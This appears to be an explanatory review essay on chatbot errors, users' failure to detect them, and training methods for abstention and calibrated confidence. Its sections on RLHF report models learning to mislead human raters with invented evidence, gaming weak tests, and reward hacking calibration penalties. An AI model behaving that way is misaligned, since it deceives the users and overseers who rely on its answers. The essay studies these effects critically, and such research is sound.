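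In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied two collections of real chatbot conversations, one that people had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to contribute. A language model sorted users' replies to 368,644 checkable claims or recommendations. In 28.7% of cases, the user checked the answer, for example by asking for a source, or challenged it by saying it was wrong or proposing a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

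The 28.7% figure doesn't measure how often users notice errors. Biswas and Lin didn't establish which answers were right, so a challenge could have been mistaken. They also couldn't see checks that users made outside the chat. They left out answers that got no reply, so the data exclude users who spot an error and leave, as well as those who believe it and leave satisfied.

Checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, the most sceptical tenth had a checking and challenging rate of about 71% or more. These sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of technical conversations but 5.2% of those about writing, possibly because someone with a technical problem can test the suggested fix.

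Users were only slightly more likely to check or challenge an answer when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. Relative to accepting the answer, they were about 10% more likely to check it and about 4% more likely to challenge it. If users normally checked 10 answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. This is a correlation, and chatbots may hedge more on questions that people would check anyway.

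Users also had little to check the answers against. Nearly a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, though correcting for detection errors brings this closer to a fifth. In the released records, which don't preserve every source users saw, only 1.3% contained a web address.

Some errors are hard to spot because nothing about the answer looks wrong. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They examined in detail the answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions.

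But the chatbots Full Fact assessed sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A reader in Scotland who gets the English rule has no reason to suspect it unless they know that the rules differ. Some chatbots also changed their answers over time, which someone who asked only once wouldn't notice. Full Fact assessed the chatbots rather than their users, so its report doesn't show how many people these errors would mislead.

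### Wrong advice and the user's own "I don't know"

People who know they don't know an answer have a reason to look it up. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that wrong advice from an AI can remove that reason. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

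Participants chose whether to see the advice in the first four experiments, but in the fifth it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for answering "I don't know". The table shows how often participants declined to answer and how often they were right.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
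|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with the AI almost never said "I don't know". Without payment, they were right only about a third as often as participants without the AI, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own. The advice also made them much more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence on a 100-point scale rose from 30 to 76 without payment and from 38 to 74 with payment.

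Paying for accuracy helped a little. In experiment 3, participants who could choose whether to see the advice asked for it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when paid for accuracy and 5.3 when not. With the AI available, payment raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments. It had no clear effect on how often participants answered "I don't know" in experiment 2, which mentioned the payment only once, at the start. In experiments 3 and 4, which reminded participants of the payment with every question, it led those with the AI to answer "I don't know" about 6 percentage points more often.

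Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this. Payment had a much smaller effect than the AI. In experiment 3, paid participants with the AI got 16% of the questions right and about 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of 6 cents a question. Those without the AI lost about half a cent a question.

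Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films could reasonably have followed the advice. The experiments don't show what would happen with a model that is usually right. The researchers also didn't tell participants after each question whether the AI had been right, so participants had no record to learn from.

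The paper also summarises experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied the accuracy of an AI's advice. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after errors, and paying them for accuracy didn't eliminate this effect. In the betting game, by contrast, five errors were enough to reduce trust when participants learned of each one immediately.

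### When undetected errors make guessing pay

A simple model shows how much the chance of detection matters to a developer that responds only to users' reactions. It extends the confidence threshold for error penalties and does not come from any of these studies.

Let p be the chance that an answer is right and d the chance that the user notices if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 point. An unnoticed error also earns 1, because the user takes it for a right answer. A noticed error loses L points, and an abstention earns nothing. The expected score from answering is

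p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)dL = 1 − (1 − p) × d × (1 + L)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > 1 − 1 / (d(1 + L))

If users notice every error, d is 1 and the threshold is L / (1 + L), the same as on a test with an answer key. The threshold falls as users notice fewer errors, as the table shows.

| Share of errors that users notice | Threshold at L = 1 | Threshold at L = 3 | Threshold at L = 9 |
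|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a noticed error loses 3 points and users notice at most a quarter of errors, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw unhedged answers rejected about a third of the wrong ones. At that rate, a guess would need more than a 25% chance of being right to raise the expected score.

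Users' reactions could therefore teach a model to be careful about some subjects and to guess about others. A model might learn to avoid offering code that might not work, because users notice when a program crashes, but to guess at dates in an obscure politician's life, because few people would notice a mistake.

Under the formula, a developer also gains as much by halving the share of errors that users notice as by halving the number of errors. Suppose one chatbot is right 80% of the time and users notice half its errors, while another is right 70% of the time and users notice a fifth of its errors. In 100 answers, users catch 10 of the first chatbot's errors and 6 of the second's. With L = 3, the first scores 0.6 points per answer and the second 0.76. Such feedback discourages the errors that users catch, but it can favour a less accurate model whose errors are harder to catch.

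Hedging can work against the developer for a similar reason. If "I'm not certain" leads a user to check an answer, the user is more likely to find any error. The hedge then helps the developer only if users are sufficiently more forgiving of hedged errors, as mock jurors were with uncertain witnesses.

The model omits several things that would strengthen the incentive to be accurate. It assigns the same penalty to every noticed error, but the betting game suggests that repeated errors do lasting damage and that distrust spreads to other subjects. An unnoticed error may also surface later in a lawsuit or a lost contract. A business can also raise d by testing a chatbot before buying it.

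### Training models on the approval of people who miss errors

Raters who approve or reject answers during training can miss errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this teaches a model, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make its errors more convincing. They trained a version of Llama 2, small even by 2024 standards, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The rewards came from models based on human judgements, one of which used votes from Chatbot Arena.

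The researchers then asked 35 people to judge answers from before and after this training. Each judge had three minutes per question, could read the passage and earned more for a correct judgement. Training with the reward model based on Arena votes raised the share of answers people accepted by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share that were right. On questions that both versions got wrong, people accepted 46.7% of the answers from before the training and 70.2% of those from after.

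The share of errors that people noticed fell from about 53% to 30%. In the formula, with L = 3, that drop would lower the threshold for guessing from 0.53 to 0.16.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one example, it supported its answer with made-up statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree.

Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming, where they rewarded a model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This training raised the share of incorrect programs that people accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programs became harder to read, but they often passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them.

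A later review cast doubt on much of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passages. The model in training received only the beginning of each one, which didn't contain enough information to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. It therefore had little opportunity to earn rewards for correct answers but could still earn them for convincing ones.

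Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a newer model, full passages and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. The shortened passages in the original don't fully explain the difference. When the team reproduced the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but it didn't fall.

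They didn't repeat the part of the study with human judges or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Their only doubt is whether the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

The review shows that the original result may not apply when a model has the information it needs to be right. It gives less reason to doubt the result for questions such as unpublished birthdays, where the model doesn't know the answer and the rater can't check it, a situation the flawed experiment accidentally recreated.

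Neither study shows that a model deliberately concealed its errors. When Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended, they are referring to the developers' intentions, not the model's. Training can produce misleading answers even if the model has no intention to mislead. For example, if programs are rewarded for passing two easy tests, training will favour programs that pass them, including those that fail on harder cases.

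To deliberately conceal an error, the model would need some internal sign that its answer was wrong and would have to shape the answer to keep people from finding out. For most of the reading questions, the model didn't have the text it needed to tell which answer was right. It did invent supporting evidence, but a model can learn to do that because it is rewarded, without aiming to hide an error.

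Wen and colleagues also tried a detector for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model in this study. There may have been no deception to find, or the detector may have missed it. A better test would use questions the model has answered correctly elsewhere, and compare its answers when it expects a careful check with those it gives when it expects none.

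## What admitting uncertainty costs a model

Customers' preference for confident answers matters less if a model can avoid most of its errors by declining only a few questions. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" to 30% of questions, as Xing imagines, might lose users, but 3% would give them little reason to leave. How many questions a model must decline to avoid most of its errors depends mostly on how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

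### Right answers lost for each error avoided

A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, which removes both wrong and right answers.

If a well-calibrated model has 10% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 10 are right, so withholding them all avoids nine errors for each right answer lost. At 50% confidence, the model loses one right answer for each error avoided, and at 90% it loses nine. As a developer raises the confidence threshold for answering, the model therefore loses more right answers for each additional error it avoids.

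A model that withholds uncertain answers loses fewer right answers for each error it avoids if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Suppose two calibrated models would each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first is 60% sure of every answer, so it answers everything or nothing, whatever the confidence threshold. The second is 95% sure of 60 answers and 7.5% sure of the other 40. With a threshold of 50%, it gives 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and avoids 37 errors but loses three right answers.

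Calibration alone therefore isn't enough, since both models are calibrated. But better calibration can improve the separation. If a model is overconfident about birthdays but not about capital cities, correcting its confidence about birthdays lets one threshold work for both topics.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage, because a method could otherwise seem to reduce errors just by answering fewer questions. Changing the prompt may do little more than make a model answer less. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), a small model given prompts that praised caution made fewer confident errors but hedged more, with only a modest gain in accuracy when it reasoned at length.

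### Training with a separate score for abstentions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained other copies with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

The training algorithm compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the ones that score above average. If some responses are wrong and the rest are "I don't know", the two-level reward scores them all −1, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-level reward scores the abstentions higher, so training reinforces them. But when one of the responses is right, it scores highest under either reward.

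The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. In half the tests, the model also received documents retrieved for the question.

| Version | Documents | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Original model | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
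| Two-level reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the three-level reward removed about 30 errors for each right answer lost, relative to the original model. Compared with the two-level reward, it avoided about 7.5 errors for each right answer lost when the model had no documents, and 3.7 when it did. Most buyers who care about errors would probably accept this tradeoff. But without documents, the model still left nearly half the questions unanswered because its knowledge was limited.

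This is also the direct test that Kalai and colleagues' argument lacked. Penalising abstentions as heavily as errors almost eliminated abstentions, but that doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models has the same cause.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + a) / 2. The table shows this threshold and the results with documents on CRAG, the question set used in training.

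| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% avoided about seven errors for each right answer lost. Raising it from 50% to 75% avoided 3.6 percentage points of errors but lost 6.1 points of right answers. This is roughly what we'd expect, because the additional answers withheld should each have had a 50–75% chance of being right.

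Some ways of teaching abstention reduce accuracy far more. For comparison, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught a model to say "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, this model left 91.3% of questions unanswered and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-level reward got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model.

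### Training with a penalty for misjudged confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold in advance, a developer can train a model to state its confidence and let users decide what to do with it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, answer it and give its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. The reward was

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

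where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

One might worry that the model could earn more by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in them. Damani and colleagues prove that it can't. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

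p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This expression is highest when q equals p, so the reward favours stating confidence honestly. It then equals p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The next table compares this reward with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. "Separation", a measure used by Steyvers and colleagues, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, with 50% for guessing. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the models trained on a version with some of the necessary paragraphs removed.

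| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 37 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 | 69% |
| Six other question sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| Six other question sets | Calibration reward | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and did not lower it elsewhere. It also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which should let a developer avoid more errors while answering the same share of questions. However, the calibration error on unfamiliar subjects was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

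Better calibration sometimes came with lower accuracy. In a separate mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues first trained a model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It became the best calibrated of the models they compared, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, against 52.5% with ordinary training.

### How a calibration reward can teach a model to give up

The proof depends on the size of the penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show what happens when a developer makes it larger. If k is the weight on the penalty, the expected reward for honest confidence is

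p − kp(1 − p)

With k = 1, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, the expected reward is never negative. With k = 2, it is negative whenever p is below 0.5. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.12, while a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets zero, so this reward favours giving up on any question the model would probably get wrong.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on another modified version of HotpotQA and measured accuracy by difficulty:

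| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Calibration penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Calibration penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the heavier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. By the end of training with such rewards, some responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

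The name is harsh in one respect. Abstaining below 50% confidence is also the best policy under the three-level reward in *TruthRL* and on AA-Omniscience's net score, and an "Unknown" with 0% confidence doesn't mislead anyone. But an invented date with 0% confidence earns the same reward, and it would mislead users if the product didn't display the confidence number.

Training can also make a model too reluctant to answer. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, a penalty of k = 2 reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level, while the model trained only for right answers solved 53% of the easy problems. The penalized model had probably stopped answering many questions that it could usually get right. The same penalty had almost no effect on another mathematics set, so developers can't assume that every test will expose a faulty reward.

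Tan and colleagues also prove that a reward free of this problem is equivalent to averaging a model's scores over open rubrics with different thresholds, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. A stated confidence of 70% counts as answering on every rubric with a threshold below 70% and abstaining on the rest. Damani and colleagues' reward is such an average, with low thresholds weighted more heavily. Training with such a reward could therefore prepare a model for the tests Kalai and colleagues propose.

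### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

Many developers train models to write out long reasoning before they answer, usually by rewarding right answers. *AbstentionBench* tested how this training affects abstention, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained correctly 24% less on average, and their abstention was worse even in mathematics and science, where the training had made them more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

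The model's reasoning often contained doubts that its final answer left out, and the model sometimes made up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but leave this out of their answers. This suggests that models may not need much new ability to admit doubt. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt listing when to abstain increased correct abstentions without adding many needless ones.

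In the Tülu 3 models, training on example answers and then on preferences between answers generally improved abstention, while the later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced it. So although reward models are biased against hedging, preference training doesn't always suppress abstention.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that the 24% figure rests on only two pairs of models. Both pairs are now old. Most of the questions were unanswerable because of flaws such as missing details or false assumptions, which is different from a model not having learned a fact like someone's birthday. OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less than its earlier models, especially when reasoning, so reasoning can reduce errors overall even if it makes a model too willing to answer flawed questions.

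Newer models show the same weakness in at least one setting. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would decline robot instructions when they should, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, in 39% of cases. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort, and its smaller versions abstained about as often as the full model.

Other recent models vary widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Gemini models about 6%, the Claude models 36–49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by an average of only 5 percentage points.

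These models differed far more in their general caution than in how they responded when the right answer was missing from the list. The cautious ones may still have judged their own knowledge well, since someone who knows nothing about Arctic ice has the same reason to abstain whether or not the right answer is listed.

What developers train a model to do seems to affect abstention more than the model's size does. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), making a model eight times larger changed its AbstentionBench score by only a few points. Training it to distinguish good reasoning from bad raised the score by 4 to 7 points over ordinary training. Rewarding shorter reasoning may also help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that it did for questions that lack necessary details.

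### The computing cost of an uncertainty estimate

Xing argues that developers of consumer chatbots have little reason to estimate uncertainty because it takes much more computation. Methods that compare several responses do take much more. The consistency check on SimpleQA needed two answers and a judgement, and a baseline in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) samples ten answers to each question, which takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once.

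A trained model can estimate its confidence in a single response. Damani and colleagues measured the average length of their models' responses, including the reasoning and the stated confidence:

| Training | Written analysis of uncertainty | Tokens, HotpotQA | Calibration error (points) | Tokens, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 92 | 37 | 142 |
| Calibration reward | No | 113 | 9 | 179 |
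| Calibration reward | Yes | 249 | 3 | 300 |

Without the written analysis, the calibrated model used about a quarter more tokens than the ordinary one and still had a much lower calibration error. The analysis added only 120 to 140 tokens, which more than doubled the length on HotpotQA but would matter little in a response of thousands of tokens. A model trained to abstain, as in *TruthRL*, doesn't need to state its confidence.

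Extra computation also sometimes improves calibration only modestly, as Damani and colleagues found when they had their model analyse the same answer several times and averaged the results. Xing's objection therefore applies to some methods, and a developer who has paid for the training can avoid most of the cost per question.

### Alternatives to a bare "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know something can often look it up. In *TruthRL*, the model trained with the three-level reward answered 31.0% of questions correctly without documents and 44.4% with them, while its errors fell slightly. Most of the gain came from questions it would otherwise have left unanswered. The original Llama model made about as many errors with documents as without them, so a model with access to information still needs to judge when that information is insufficient. Wei and colleagues didn't test how users responded.

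If the user has the missing information, the model can ask for it. Asking for the dog's weight is more useful than refusing or guessing. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of clarifying questions on 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half of them answered two questions before they saw the AI's recommendation.

Those participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time examining the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. People were more likely to miss a broken requirement if the AI had asked about that part of the decision. In one scenario, for example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the AI asked whether users wanted to install it themselves.

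The recommendations also followed the preferences people had given, so the extra satisfaction may have come as much from better-tailored advice as from the questions. Either way, clarifying questions seem to avoid the commercial cost of admitting uncertainty, but they may also make it harder for users to notice errors.

A model can also express uncertainty about only part of an answer. In Do and Geyer's experiment, 148 IBM employees read short biographies in which 43% of the facts were wrong. The researchers highlighted the doubtful details for some participants. For others, they replaced those details with "[..]" or made them vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants then judged whether a statement about the person was correct.

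| Doubtful details | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Intention to use (1 to 5) | Completeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 2.26 | 3.45 |
| Highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 2.46 | 3.39 |
| Removed | 3.87 | 86% | 2.83 | 3.07 |
| Made vaguer | 3.87 | 90% | 2.90 | 3.43 |

Removing doubtful details or making them vaguer raised trust, and it also improved people's judgements compared with highlighting those details. The differences in intention to use and completeness could be due to chance, but these results give no sign that withholding doubtful details drives users away.

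The test made both methods look better than they would in practice, because people had already labelled which facts were wrong. Without those labels, a model would remove some true details and leave some false ones, and readers couldn't tell where it had made these mistakes. A model also needs some information to give a vaguer answer. It can answer that Kalai was born in autumn if it has learned only the season, but not if it has learned nothing about the date.

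A model can make a refusal less frustrating by how it words it. According to Do and Geyer, Wester and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more satisfied when a chatbot declined a request but offered to discuss something related than when it just said it couldn't help. That study covered refusals in general. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, it might similarly offer their university or field of research, but this helps only if the user can use that information.
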